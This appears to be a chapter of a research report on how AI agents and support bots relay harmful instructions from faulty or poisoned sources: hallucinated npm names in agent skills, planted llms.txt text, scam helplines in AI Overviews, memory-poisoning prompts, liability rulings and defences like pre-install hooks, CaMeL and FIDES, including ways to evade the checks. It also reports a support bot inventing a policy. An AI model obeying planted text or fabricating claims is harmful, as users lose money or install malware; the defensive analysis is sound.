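The Clerk page now includes an option that tells npx which package contains the program, so the command always uses Clerk's plugin. Mondo reports that it isn't known whether the malware infected any machine. The case shows that at least one attacker looked for such names, but it doesn't provide an example of an agent that caused damage by following the page.

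### An invented name in 237 repositories

In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* described a command for a program that, unlike the one in Clerk's command, had never existed. Eriksen had been collecting npx commands from GitHub and from the README files and scripts of npm packages, and checking whether anyone had published the packages they named. Many did not exist. The name of one missing package, react-codeshift, appeared in more than 200 GitHub repositories.

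Eriksen attributes the name to a language model that combined the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The first is a general tool from Facebook for rewriting code automatically, and the second does the same for code that uses React, a popular library for building web pages. The combined name sounds right, and the commands also contained believable file paths.

He traced it to a change in a GitHub repository on October 17, 2025, which added 47 agent skills. A model had written all of them, apparently without human review. At least two contained commands that used react-codeshift.

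Other people then copied the files. About 100 repositories were forks (copies made through GitHub) that kept the skill in the same place. One user put it in more than 30 of their own repositories. Someone translated it into Japanese, and someone else changed the command to work with a different package runner but kept the invented name. By the time Eriksen registered the package on January 14, its name appeared in 237 repositories.

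All 237 instances came from the same source, so the number measures how often the error was copied, not how often models made it. None of the repositories was a major project. Still, the case shows that a long series of people and programs can handle a command without discovering that it has never worked. Most of them probably never ran it, since a skill can contain many instructions and an agent uses only those that apply to its task.

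Eriksen uploaded an empty package and tracked its downloads. There were about 74 on the first day, which is normal for a new package, and 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. He says that downloads of unused packages normally fall to zero after the first day, and concludes that the later downloads came from agents following the skill.

That explanation is reasonable, but the evidence is thin. There were only 12 downloads, and Eriksen describes the packages he compares them with in general terms. A download count doesn't show who requested the package or what program they used. Some of the requests could have come from people who copied the command, or from scanners that reached the package late. The evidence from Hertz's packages is considerably stronger because they recorded their parent processes.

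The case is more useful as an example of how one model's error becomes an instruction that another model follows. The first model made the mistake without being compromised or misled by a bad document. Once the mistake was in a skill file, it looked like any other instruction, and an agent that relied on it would be misled in the same way as the support agent. Nothing in the file shows that a model wrote the command or that nobody tested it.

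Copying can also make the error look more credible. An agent that doubts the name and searches for it will find many repositories that use it. Like the search agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments, it may treat their apparent agreement as support without checking whether they share an origin. The shared origin is hard to see here because forks, a translation and rearranged folders all look slightly different.

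The repositories may also end up in the training data of later models, which could then suggest the name without reading any document. Eriksen does not claim this has happened, but the sessions Glow's researchers reviewed show that models can keep suggesting a package long after its owner has abandoned it. Correcting the original file would not remove the name from a model that had already learned it.

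Companies can introduce the same kind of error into their manuals by having a model write them. Some of the 120 faulty files that Hertz's team found may have got their errors this way, but the published counts don't separate invented names from typing mistakes and abandoned packages.

Models also invent web addresses, a problem studied by Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. The danger is similar, because an outsider can register an invented domain and wait for visitors. This may be the more direct risk for an agent that only gives advice, because a customer doesn't have to install anything to be harmed. If they ask where to log in or get a refund, the agent could send them to an invented domain where a fake login page collects their password.

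An invented address is also harder to investigate than one repeated from a faulty manual. The investigator has no faulty page to compare with the support agent's answer, unless somebody has since copied the address into a page.

### Instructions that someone planted

The faults described so far began as mistakes, whereas planted instructions are text that someone wrote to influence a model. Google scanned crawled web pages for such text and reported a 32% relative increase in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026.

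A relative increase doesn't show how common the cases are, because a rise from 25 to 33 and a rise from 25,000 to 33,000 are both 32%. The result suggests that attackers are taking more interest in the method, but it can't be used to estimate the chance that an agent will meet a malicious page on a given task.

The security company Forcepoint collected ten planted instructions aimed at AI models. Ten examples can show what forms these instructions take, but not how often each form occurs. Some of the ten were harmless. A site owner may address a model as a joke, or to ask it to describe the site in a certain way, so an automatic scan that counts every such instruction as an attack will overstate the danger.

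Such scans can also understate how much documentation is unsafe, because they look for text that resembles an order to a model. The line in Clerk's documentation was an ordinary install command, and a false product review or an invented travel advisory may contain no order. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, false claims on ordinary-looking pages influenced models far more often than hidden instructions did. The planted text that is easiest to find may therefore not be the kind that most often works.

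Attackers could also alter a company's own llms.txt file if they had some way to edit it, such as an employee's account. webhosting.today argues that hosting companies would be slow to notice, and says that none of the 110 companies it found publishing the file had a control that would detect a change. That is a strong claim, because an outsider can't easily see what a company monitors. Still, staff who never open the file are unlikely to notice a change, and an agent may repeat the altered text as the company's own statement.

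### Files that almost nobody requests

The surveys so far measure what is on the web, not what agents read. According to the Ahrefs study, 97% of published llms.txt files received no requests. Faults in these files can still matter, because Hertz's packages received callbacks from large companies within an hour.

This is partly because most of the files have little to do with software. Common Crawl, which maintains a public archive of web pages, traced most of the files it examined to templates, many of them from the website builder Wix. A restaurant or hotel may have an llms.txt file because its website builder created one. Coding agents have no reason to read it, and it probably contains no install command.

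Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* reports that 44.9% of the files advertise an agent endpoint, an address where an agent can use a site's services directly, and 6.6% contain terms of use or statements about rights. Howard's specification mentions neither. The endpoints give the file more influence than a reading list would have, because an agent that follows one may send data or place an order. If the address lapses, its next owner could receive those requests.

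Another 2.54% of the files, or about 14,800, are on parked domains, which are registered names with no real website, often for sale. These files promote the domains to agents, so an agent that follows an old link to a lapsed domain might find a sales pitch written for agents, though this is not an attack. Common Crawl also found that 1.20% of the files matched a list of words typical of spam, but this is at best a rough estimate of spam because a word list can also flag legitimate businesses. It found that a small share of the files contained instructions addressed to the model reading them.

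The share of unsafe files and the share of unsafe readings can be very different. Suppose that agents read file *i* a total of *r*ᵢ times, and let *u*ᵢ be 1 if the file is unsafe and 0 if it is not. The share of readings that involve an unsafe file is

Σ *r*ᵢ*u*ᵢ / Σ *r*ᵢ.

A file that nobody reads has an *r* of 0 and adds nothing to either sum. In an invented set of 10,000 files, agents read 300 (3%) and 150 are unsafe (1.5%). If the unsafe files were spread evenly through the set, only four or five of the 300 would be unsafe. If all 150 were among the 300, an agent choosing one of the 300 at random would have a 50% chance of getting an unsafe one. The survey percentages are compatible with either result, and with none of the 300 being unsafe.

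The faults Hertz's team looked for are likely to be more common in the llms.txt files that agents read than in the hundreds of thousands created by website builders, because install commands are mostly in software documentation, where Howard reports the heaviest use of llms.txt. The difference may not be large, because the most heavily used documentation also has the most readers who could report a mistake.

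The way agents use llms.txt also explains why so many copies receive no requests. Cloudflare's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score* compares the file to a sitemap, which lists a site's pages, except that llms.txt is meant for a language model to read rather than for a crawler to index. A search engine's crawler visits a site repeatedly even if nobody is interested in it, but an agent has a reason to open llms.txt only when its user asks about the site's product. A small software company's file might go unread for months, and then an agent might read it, run the install command and give a stranger access to its user's machine.

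Even if llms.txt gets little traffic, agents can still read the faulty text elsewhere. Clerk published its command on an ordinary reference page as well as in the documentation it prepared for models. An agent that found the page through a search engine would have read the same command without requesting llms.txt, and Ahrefs' measure would not have counted the visit.

A support agent may leave even less trace. Its deployer can copy the company's manual into a private collection that the agent searches for every customer, so the public file could receive no requests while the agent repeats its contents hundreds of times a day. For such an agent, whether its own company's manual contains a fault matters much more than the proportion of faulty files on the web.

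## Reported cases in customer service, and who answers for the advice

A customer who reads an install command in the company's manual also sees the steps around it and perhaps a date that shows the page's age. The support agent may give the command without either, and the customer has more reason to trust it than a stranger's advice in a forum because it comes under the company's name.

An agent also repeats a mistake more consistently than people do. If ten human support workers use the same faulty manual, one may have tried a command in it and another may remember a complaint about that command. An agent that retrieves the same passage for every installation question will give nearly the same answer until somebody corrects the passage.

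### One page and many customers

Some invented figures show how the harm can build up. Suppose the support agent has 20,000 conversations a month and retrieves the page with the faulty install line in 3% of them. It relays the line in 80% of those conversations, and 25% of the customers who receive it run it. The number of customers who install the stranger's package each month is then

20,000 × 0.03 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 120.

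The agent in this example has no tools that could harm anyone directly. It only searches the manual and writes text, but each month the stranger's code reaches 120 machines that the company can't inspect.

Some of these customers would have been harmed even without the agent, because they would have looked up the manual and copied the same line. If that is true of 40 of them, the agent caused the harm to the other 80.

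The total also depends on how soon somebody complains. If each affected customer independently has a 2% chance of noticing and reporting the problem, the first report will come, on average, from the fiftieth customer (1 / 0.02 = 50). At 0.5%, it will come, on average, from the two-hundredth. Customers notice a dead link at once, but they have little to report when malware quietly copies their login keys.

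### Telephone numbers that belong to scammers

Few cases of real harm are well documented, and the clearest involve AI search rather than companies' own support agents. A journalist can repeat a search and open the links under the answer, but outsiders have much less to examine when a customer talks privately with a support agent.

In 2025 Alex Rivlin, who runs a real-estate company in Las Vegas, searched Google for Royal Caribbean's customer service number to book a shuttle to a cruise ship. According to The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025), he called a number highlighted in Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google shows for some searches. The person who answered knew the shuttle's price and pickup points in Venice, and Rivlin agreed to pay $768. When two suspicious charges appeared on his card the next day, he cancelled the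 card and got the charges reversed.

The reporter and Mike Blumenthal, a search analyst, then found Google and ChatGPT giving the same number for other cruise lines, including Disney and Princess. According to The Washington Post, scammers usually cause this by posting a number they control on review sites and message boards and describing it as a company's helpline. If the claim appears often enough, a search system may treat it as credible. OpenAI said that many of the pages ChatGPT had cited for the number appeared to be gone, which supports this explanation for ChatGPT. Planted pages were probably also the source of the number in Rivlin's AI Overview, though this is an inference.

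In these cases the source was tainted and the search system was misled, since it was still looking for the number its user wanted.

Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* describes another victim, who searched for the phone number of Swiggy Instamart, an Indian delivery service. The person who answered the call asked the victim to share their screen and accept a request for money. Swiggy Instamart offers support only by chat, so any phone number in the search answer would have been false. A scammer can easily mislead a search system looking for one, because there is no official number to check against.

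Security companies have found some of the planted material. CYJAX's *Engine fault* reports more than 154 web addresses posing as support pages for 14 airlines, including KLM, Delta and Lufthansa. The pages were unstyled text, which CYJAX thinks was meant to help search engines' crawlers read them. Human visitors would probably find such a page suspicious, but people who read an AI search answer don't see what its source looked like.

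ZeroFox found false contact numbers on legitimate websites, including university ones, and says that models such as Gemini treat pages from .edu and .gov addresses as more reliable. That claim about the models is best taken as a guess, because it concerns the inner workings of other companies' products. It fits the finding by Zhu, Li and colleagues that Gemini Deep Research accepted false documents far more often when they seemed to come from prestigious institutions.

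In December 2025 Aurascape reported that an AI search system had given a scam call centre's number as an airline's official hotline. A question about booking with British Airways produced the same number, and Google's AI Overview gave several false numbers for Emirates, with step-by-step booking instructions. The scammers had changed what the models read. Aurascape's lead researcher, Qi Deng, stressed that the models had not made the numbers up and that nobody had bypassed their safety rules. The three security companies have a commercial interest in the threat, but their findings agree with what the Post's reporter saw.

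The problem continued into 2026. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) repeated WIRED's warning that people who answer the false numbers may try to get payment details from callers. WIRED's *Google's AI Overviews can scam you* is more cautious than the security companies about how the numbers get into AI Overviews, and offers only a best guess that scammers plant them on many obscure sites. Google told WIRED that its spam protections are highly effective at keeping scams out of AI Overviews.

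None of this shows how often people receive a scammer's number. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* gives a percentage, but the figure comes from a marketing agency's own test, and a wrong number isn't necessarily a scammer's. It may be out of date, belong to another department or be made up by the model.

False reassurance can be as harmful as a false instruction. In *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit*, the consumer writer Ruairi O'Shea (July 2025) says that his partner received an email warning that her device had a virus. He searched for the sender's address, and Google's AI Overview described it as legitimate, but the email was a scam. An answer like this could come from a planted page or from a model's guess based on an official-looking address, and the reader can't tell which.

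### Companies that plant their own recommendations

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses were manipulating their customers' AI assistants. Microsoft's *Manipulating AI memory for profit* describes web pages with a "Summarize with AI" button, a link that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. Besides the request for a summary, the text includes an instruction to remember something about the company, so that the assistant will favour it in later recommendations.

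According to a summary by the security company Aviatrix, Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries over 60 days. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, puts the number of companies at over 50. The entry's summary is labeled as AI-generated, so a model may have misreported its source by turning 50 prompts into 50 companies.

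Like the travel assistant in Forcepoint's demonstration, an assistant that obeys the button is compromised when it saves the memory and misled later, when the visitor asks which bank or clinic to use. However, Microsoft counted attempts, which don't show that an assistant stored the instruction or that a customer acted on it.

### An invented policy

A support agent can also give harmful answers when nothing it read was false. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI code editor, complained that it logged them out whenever they switched computers. An AI support bot that signed its emails "Sam" told one of them that this was a new policy and that a subscription covered only one device. Cursor had no such policy. After users posted the reply online and some said they would cancel, a co-founder apologised on Reddit and said the bot's answer was wrong.

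According to the company, Sam made up an explanation and had not been compromised or misled. The explanation was believable because it came under the company's name. A customer who received the reply could not have told it apart from an accurate summary of a real policy or a faithful copy of a mistaken help page.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known legal decision on a support chatbot involved Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to look for a flight from Vancouver. The airline offered reduced bereavement fares, and its chatbot said that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the refund on November 17, within the limit.

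Air Canada refused Moffatt's claim. The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to a policy page that ruled out claims made after the journey. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. The claimant has to prove that

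- the company owed them a duty of care;
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
- it made the statement negligently;
- they reasonably relied on the statement;
- their reliance caused a loss.

Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who heard the case, found for Moffatt on every point. He held that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. He also found that the airline could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another.

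The airline also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

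He awarded $650.88 in damages, and $812.02 in total with interest and fees. By his own figures for the fares, taxes and charges, the damages should have been $670.88, but he made two $10 arithmetic errors, both in the airline's favour.

Lawyers differ on how much weight the decision deserves. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls it a milestone, but also a gradual step from earlier law on tools that companies program in advance. The legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, describes it as a low-level decision that analyses the problem only superficially, though he expects many similar cases. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt used it weeks before ChatGPT was released, so it may not have been a language model.

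Air Canada's page was correct and its chatbot was wrong, while the agent in the invented support case accurately repeats a page that is wrong. That difference probably helps the support customer. The manual is the company's own statement, so a claim against the company would not depend on the agent. The customer's reliance on the advice is also easier to defend, because checking the manual would turn up the same bad command, whereas the link Moffatt was given led to the correct policy.

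Other parts of the claim, such as causation, would be harder to prove. Air Canada's mistake led directly to Moffatt's loss, but in the support case a stranger registered the package name and uploaded malware, and the company could argue that this crime caused the damage. The customer's best answer is that the crime was a foreseeable result of the company's carelessness, because the danger of an unclaimed name is that a stranger can register it.

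If the bad command came from the public forum rather than the manual, a court would have to decide whether it was careless to let the agent treat forum posts as a source. Moffatt's case offers little guidance on that. It also does not settle whether a disclaimer would have protected Air Canada, because the airline relied on its contract terms without giving the tribunal a copy.

### German rulings on AI answers

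On May 12, 2026, Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic-treatment company whose website chatbot had described its two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The two doctors did not hold those titles, according to MME (2026). The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had demanded a formal promise to stop, and sued when the company neither gave one nor paid the cost of the warning letter. Aesthetify had shut the chatbot down and called its answers an oversight it had already dealt with.

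The court still ordered the company to stop making the claims. It treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own misleading commercial acts under German competition law. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) notes that the court, like the Canadian tribunal, rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. The firm sees the two cases as early signs that judges will hold a chatbot's statements to the same standards as a static web page.

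When advice comes from tainted sources, the Hamm approach is in one way more useful than Moffatt's case, because a consumer association can bring the claim without waiting for a customer to lose money and prove why. But an order to stop doesn't compensate anyone, and the ruling may be overturned. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not yet final in June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

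Sixteen days later, Munich Regional Court I decided a case about Google's AI Overviews. Two related publishing companies had found that searching for a company name with the German word for "scam" produced an overview linking them to fraud and subscription traps. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), Google's autocomplete suggested that search. The publishers complained on February 2, 2026, and a search eight days later still produced similar text.

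The overview cited a law firm's article. The publishers said the overview had mixed in information about unrelated businesses, and a later version warned readers not to confuse the publishers with those businesses. By the publishers' account, the model invented the connection, and the article was not tainted, since a warning about dishonest companies can be accurate.

Google argued that it should be treated as a search engine. German courts have long treated search engines as "indirect interferers" when they list other people's false statements, as Vetrugno (2026) explains in *A German Ruling on AI Overviews*. Google argued that it was therefore liable only once someone had alerted it to an obvious violation. The court ruled that Google was a "direct interferer", which made it responsible for the statement as its own.

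PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's reasons for denying Google host privilege: the overviews are in their own words, they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and the victims would otherwise have had no legal remedy. On the last point, Financial Express' *Google held liable for AI Mode’s incorrect* explains that the publishers could not have sued the websites Google cited, because those websites had never made the false claims.

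Only the first reason clearly applies when the source itself is false. If a web page had really accused the publishers of fraud and the overview had repeated it, the claim would have been in a source, and the publishers could have sued the page's author. Under the judgment's published headnotes, the operator is liable for untrue statements in its overviews generally, with no exception for such cases. But an editor wrote the headnotes, and the court didn't have to decide a case of this kind.

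The people who sued in Munich were the subjects of the false statement, while Rivlin was a reader who relied on one. A ruling that Google is responsible for damaging a company's reputation does not establish that Google must repay someone who phoned a scammer. Google said it would appeal, according to ABP Live's *German Court Holds Google Responsible For Fake AI Responses*.

A Hamburg court had ruled more moderately in September 2025, in a case about an AI Overview that said customers had harshly criticized a company. etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026) reports that Google ignored the company's request to remove the text and could not produce solid sources for it in court. The judges attributed the overview directly to Google but did not hold it liable for every error. Google's duty to act began when the company gave specific proof that the statement was false.

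LG Berlin II's *Urteil vom 01.06.2026* (2026) rejected a perfume company's application over AI-generated content about imitations of its scents. The application rested on trade mark and competition law, so its rejection doesn't contradict the rulings on false statements about a company's conduct.

### What EU law adds

The Munich judges also found that the EU's AI Act did not help the publishers. At most, it let them complain to a supervisory authority, in addition to any remedies they had under other laws.

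The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) may help some victims. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim doesn't use professionally. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as Moffatt's fare or the money a caller pays to a scammer. If the stranger's package destroyed a customer's family photographs, the customer might have a claim, but a programmer who lost only work files would not.

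It is also unclear whether bad advice makes an agent defective. Under the directive's preamble, information such as the contents of e-books is not a product. A company could therefore argue that its agent's software worked properly and that only the information in the manual was wrong. That argument is weaker if the agent left out a warning or invented a command, because then the software produced the error.

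### Who should bear the loss

The scammer or the stranger who uploaded the malware is most to blame, but customers can rarely find them. The customer then bears the loss unless the law shifts it to whoever deployed the agent, the model's developer or the publisher of the faulty page.

The deployer is the natural first choice to answer for harmful advice. It decides what the agent reads and may promise, it saves money on staff, and it can correct a bad instruction for every customer at once. If it has to pay for the harm, it has a reason to check the manual before a customer runs a command from it.

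Deployers can reply that some errors would get past any reasonable check. A company that had to pay for those too might withdraw its agent or make it refuse any risky question, and many customers would lose correct answers. This is a good argument against liability without fault, but a much weaker one against liability for negligence, since a company can quickly look up whether it owns the package names in its own manual.

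The Hamburg court's duty to react is a possible compromise, but it works better for damaged reputations than for malware. A company will probably notice a false statement about itself and complain. In the invented calculation, about 50 customers would install the stranger's package before anyone reported it, and they would get no compensation if liability began only after notice.

Model developers are further from the customer, but only they can retrain a model that handles its sources badly. In Bagmar and Saraf's npm test, GPT-5.5 usually left out a security warning that Claude Opus 4.8 always passed on. If a support agent leaves out a warning in the manual, the manual's writer has done nothing wrong, and the deployer may not have known that the model tends to omit warnings.

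A model's developer can argue that it has never seen the company's manual, and that a model is working as intended when it accurately repeats an official install line. It can add that the same model behaves differently under another company's harness, as Bagmar and Saraf also found. These arguments are convincing where the manual is at fault, but they don't help Google with AI Overviews, because Google both develops and deploys the model.

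In the support case, the company that deployed the agent also published the faulty page, so responsibility isn't split between publisher and deployer. Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent relies on someone else's documentation. A publisher that corrects its page helps everyone who reads it, including agents whose deployers don't know about the problem.

A publisher may have taken ordinary care even when an agent gives harmful advice from its pages. Clerk's instructions, for example, were safe for a reader who followed them in order. The universities whose websites carried false helplines presumably did not write them. Much software documentation is also free, and volunteers might stop writing it if they were liable for every way someone else's agent could misuse it. It seems fairer to hold a publisher responsible for failing to register a name it should have than for how an agent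 split up its page.

Rivlin largely blamed the scammers and himself. In Munich, Google similarly argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. This view is partly reasonable, since Rivlin noticed an unfamiliar company name on the credit card charge, and a user who ignores a clear warning should bear part of the loss.

Courts have so far been unreceptive to the argument. The Munich judges found that the overview was complete in itself and that nothing in it suggested to readers that it might be unreliable. Moffatt won even though the correct policy was one click away.

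Checking the links also catches only some errors. Bonk (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, mentions a study that found AI Overviews regularly contain facts their cited sources don't support. A careful reader could catch those errors, but not errors in the sources themselves.

To assign blame, a court also needs to know what the agent read. A customer with a screenshot can prove what the agent said, but the deployer may be the only one who knows whether the error came from the manual, a forum post or the model. Air Canada was in the best position to prove the correct bereavement fare but offered no evidence of it, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure. By the same reasoning, a company that keeps no record of what its agent retrieved could struggle to convince a court that someone else was at fault.

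## Which defences work against which failure

Researchers designed most defences to stop attackers from taking over agents, and usually test them with planted orders. The support agent in the invented case never receives such an order, so a defence can score perfectly in those tests and still let the manual's install line through.

Three situations show the difference. In the forum case, a stranger posts an order to send account details to an outside address, and a compromised agent sends them. In the install case, a stranger registers the package name used in the manual's install command, and a misled agent with command-line access then runs the command. In the relay case, a misled agent without command-line access gives the same command to a customer.

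### Training models to rank instructions

Rules such as OpenAI's Chain of Command rank instructions by source, but a model has to learn to apply them. Developers can teach it with example conversations in which a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked one. For instance, a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an order to email the user's files to a stranger. Training makes the model more likely to write the summary and less likely to send the email. The examples should also include harmless instructions that fit the user's request, or the model may learn to ignore useful ones.

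In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, Iqbal (2026) cites SecAlign, a training method based on preference optimisation. Preference optimisation raises the probability of a good answer relative to a bad answer to the same prompt. Iqbal concludes that such methods reduce prompt injection but do not eliminate it.

Current models vary widely in how well they resist planted orders. Chow and colleagues tested ordinary web agents, which choose each step after reading the latest page, against 84 attacks on copies of a code-hosting site and a discussion forum. No attack reached its goal with Claude Sonnet 4.6, although 25% of the forum attacks influenced the steps of the browser-only agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 46% of the attacks on the code-hosting site and 50% of those on the forum influenced the browser-only agent. Training probably explains part of this gap, but the models also differ in other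 ways.

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Iqbal). David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also doubts that anyone will ever completely prevent it.

Better ranking would help in the forum case but would do little in the other two, because the manual's install line doesn't conflict with anything the customer asked for.

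### Security prompts

A deployer that can't retrain a model can still add a warning to its instructions. Bagmar and Saraf tried three warnings on the three GPT models in Codex CLI. The shortest told the agent to be careful about security. A longer one told it to verify package names and sources and to warn the user about anything suspicious. The most specific named the installer options that select a registry and told the agent to flag any that pointed away from PyPI. The table shows how often the agents caught two of the attacks, with each figure based on 15 runs.

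| Attack | No warning | Be careful | Verify names and sources | Flag specific options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry address hidden in the requirements file | 0% | 33% | 87% | 93% |
| Version with a known vulnerability | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rise from 0% to 33% may be smaller than it looks, because the same models caught the hidden registry in 9 of 30 runs in the main experiment without a warning. The two more detailed warnings clearly helped.

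None of the warnings mentioned package versions. When Bagmar and Saraf told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check every requested version against published security flaws, it refused a vulnerable package in all 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 without the instruction. The model evidently had the information but usually didn't use it unless instructed to. A deployer that relies on prompts therefore has to anticipate each danger.

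A warning in a prompt also removes none of the agent's capabilities, so an agent that overlooks it can do as much damage as before, as Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*.

In the install case, a warning about names and sources would probably fail because the package name matches the manual and the source is the ordinary public registry. The prompt would have to tell the agent to find out who owns the package, and the agent would need a reliable place to look. Bagmar and Saraf didn't test a prompt of this kind. They also don't report a false-alarm rate for their warnings, so it is unknown how often the warnings cause needless refusals.

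In one test, Sonnet installed a package from an untrusted local registry in all 10 runs. When the user then asked for a quick security review, Sonnet found the problem every time, but the package's code had already run. A reply to a customer is easier to stop, because the harness can hold it until a review is finished. Asking for a review could therefore catch harmful instructions before they reach the customer, provided the reviewing model can check facts outside the manual.

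### Checks before an install command runs

Bagmar and Saraf also built a defence that doesn't depend on the model detecting the problem. It is a hook, a program that the harness runs automatically at a set point, in this case just before Claude Code runs a Python install command. The hook reads the command, performs seven checks and blocks it if any check fails. It gives the agent the reasons, so that the agent can correct the command or tell the user.

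The hook compares each package name with popular ones to find likely misspellings, confirms that the package exists on PyPI, and flags any package first published less than 30 days ago. It also looks for unfamiliar registries in the command, registry addresses hidden in requirements files, and altered installer settings. It then checks the requested version against a public database of known vulnerabilities. To avoid pointless alarms, it blocks a vulnerable version only when a fixed one is available.

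The hook caught the attack in 10 of the 11 test scenarios. It missed the install command in the error message because the package named there exists on PyPI. Every agent had caught that attack without the hook, but none had refused the vulnerable versions that the hook blocks, so the two kinds of protection work well together.

Bagmar and Saraf built the hook for these scenarios, so the score shows that the checks work as designed but not how they would handle new attacks. The hook also reads only the install command, so it misses installation methods that don't name the package there. Its name and source checks wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded packages, including tomli, whose name is one letter away from toml. This false-alarm rate excludes the age check and less popular packages.

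In the install case, the existence check blocks the command as long as nobody owns the package name. Once the stranger registers it, that check passes, and only the check on the package's age still blocks the command. An attacker can get past that one too by uploading something harmless, waiting 30 days and then adding the malware. All seven checks then pass, since the name doesn't resemble a popular one, the registry is PyPI and no database lists a flaw.

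A check could still catch the package, but only if it established who owns it. A company knows its own registry accounts, so it could give the hook a list of them and have it block any package that the manual presents as the company's but another account publishes. This is harder for an agent that uses documentation from many publishers, because its deployer doesn't know all their accounts.

Bagmar and Saraf propose that registries offer a reputation service for agents to query before installing a package, but they haven't tested one. Such a service might warn about a package with few downloads and an unknown maintainer, though the company's own little-known tool could trigger the same warning.

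The hook has no effect in the relay case, because the support agent never runs an install command itself. A deployer could run similar checks, including one for ownership, on any command in a draft reply, but the hook's results don't show how well that would work.

### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, tries to limit what an agent can do even after hostile text has fooled one of its models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. One model receives the user's request, which the design treats as trusted, and writes a plan as a short program before any outside text arrives. For the customer's question, the plan might be:

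```
page = search_manual("install command-line tool")
command = extract(page, "install command")
reply(command)
```

An interpreter, an ordinary program with no language model, runs the plan and makes the tool calls. For the second line, the interpreter gives the page to another model, which has no tools and can only return a value. An instruction hidden in the page can corrupt that value, but it can't add a line to the plan.

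A corrupted value can still be dangerous, for example if the plan uses it as an email address. CaMeL therefore attaches a label to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that checks the tool, the values and their labels, then allows or denies the call. A policy might forbid sending account details to an address taken from a forum post.

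Microsoft's FIDES uses similar labels, but its model plans as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data one label for confidentiality and another for integrity, meaning whether the source is trustworthy. Information-flow control is the method of carrying these labels along as the agent combines data. If a result *y* depends on inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, its label is

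L(*y*) = L(*x*₁) ⊔ L(*x*₂) ⊔ … ⊔ L(*x*ₙ),

where ⊔ combines labels so that the result keeps every restriction on its inputs. One untrusted web page in the model's context therefore makes the whole context untrusted, and a policy can then stop the agent from sending email or running commands.

That rule alone would stop many tasks. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable that the planning model can pass to a tool without reading. When the planning model needs information from the text, a second model without tools extracts it in a fixed format, which restricts what an attacker can send to the planning model.

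FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests, when Costa and colleagues gave it suitable policies. Without policy checks, practical attacks remained possible against every design they compared, including FIDES. With policy checks, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1.

CaMeL's results vary more. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a competing defence, reports that none of 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL to run the comparison and have an interest in the outcome.

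CaMeL's planning model writes its program before seeing any results, so it needs a description of the format each tool returns. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that agents needed these descriptions to be reasonably useful, and treats writing them as a modest, one-time job. In *AutoDojo* (2026), which tests defences with generated attacks, results for CaMeL and a similar defence called DRIFT also varied widely by model. Across nine pairings of a defence and a model, agents completed between 26.3% and 66.7% of ordinary tasks.

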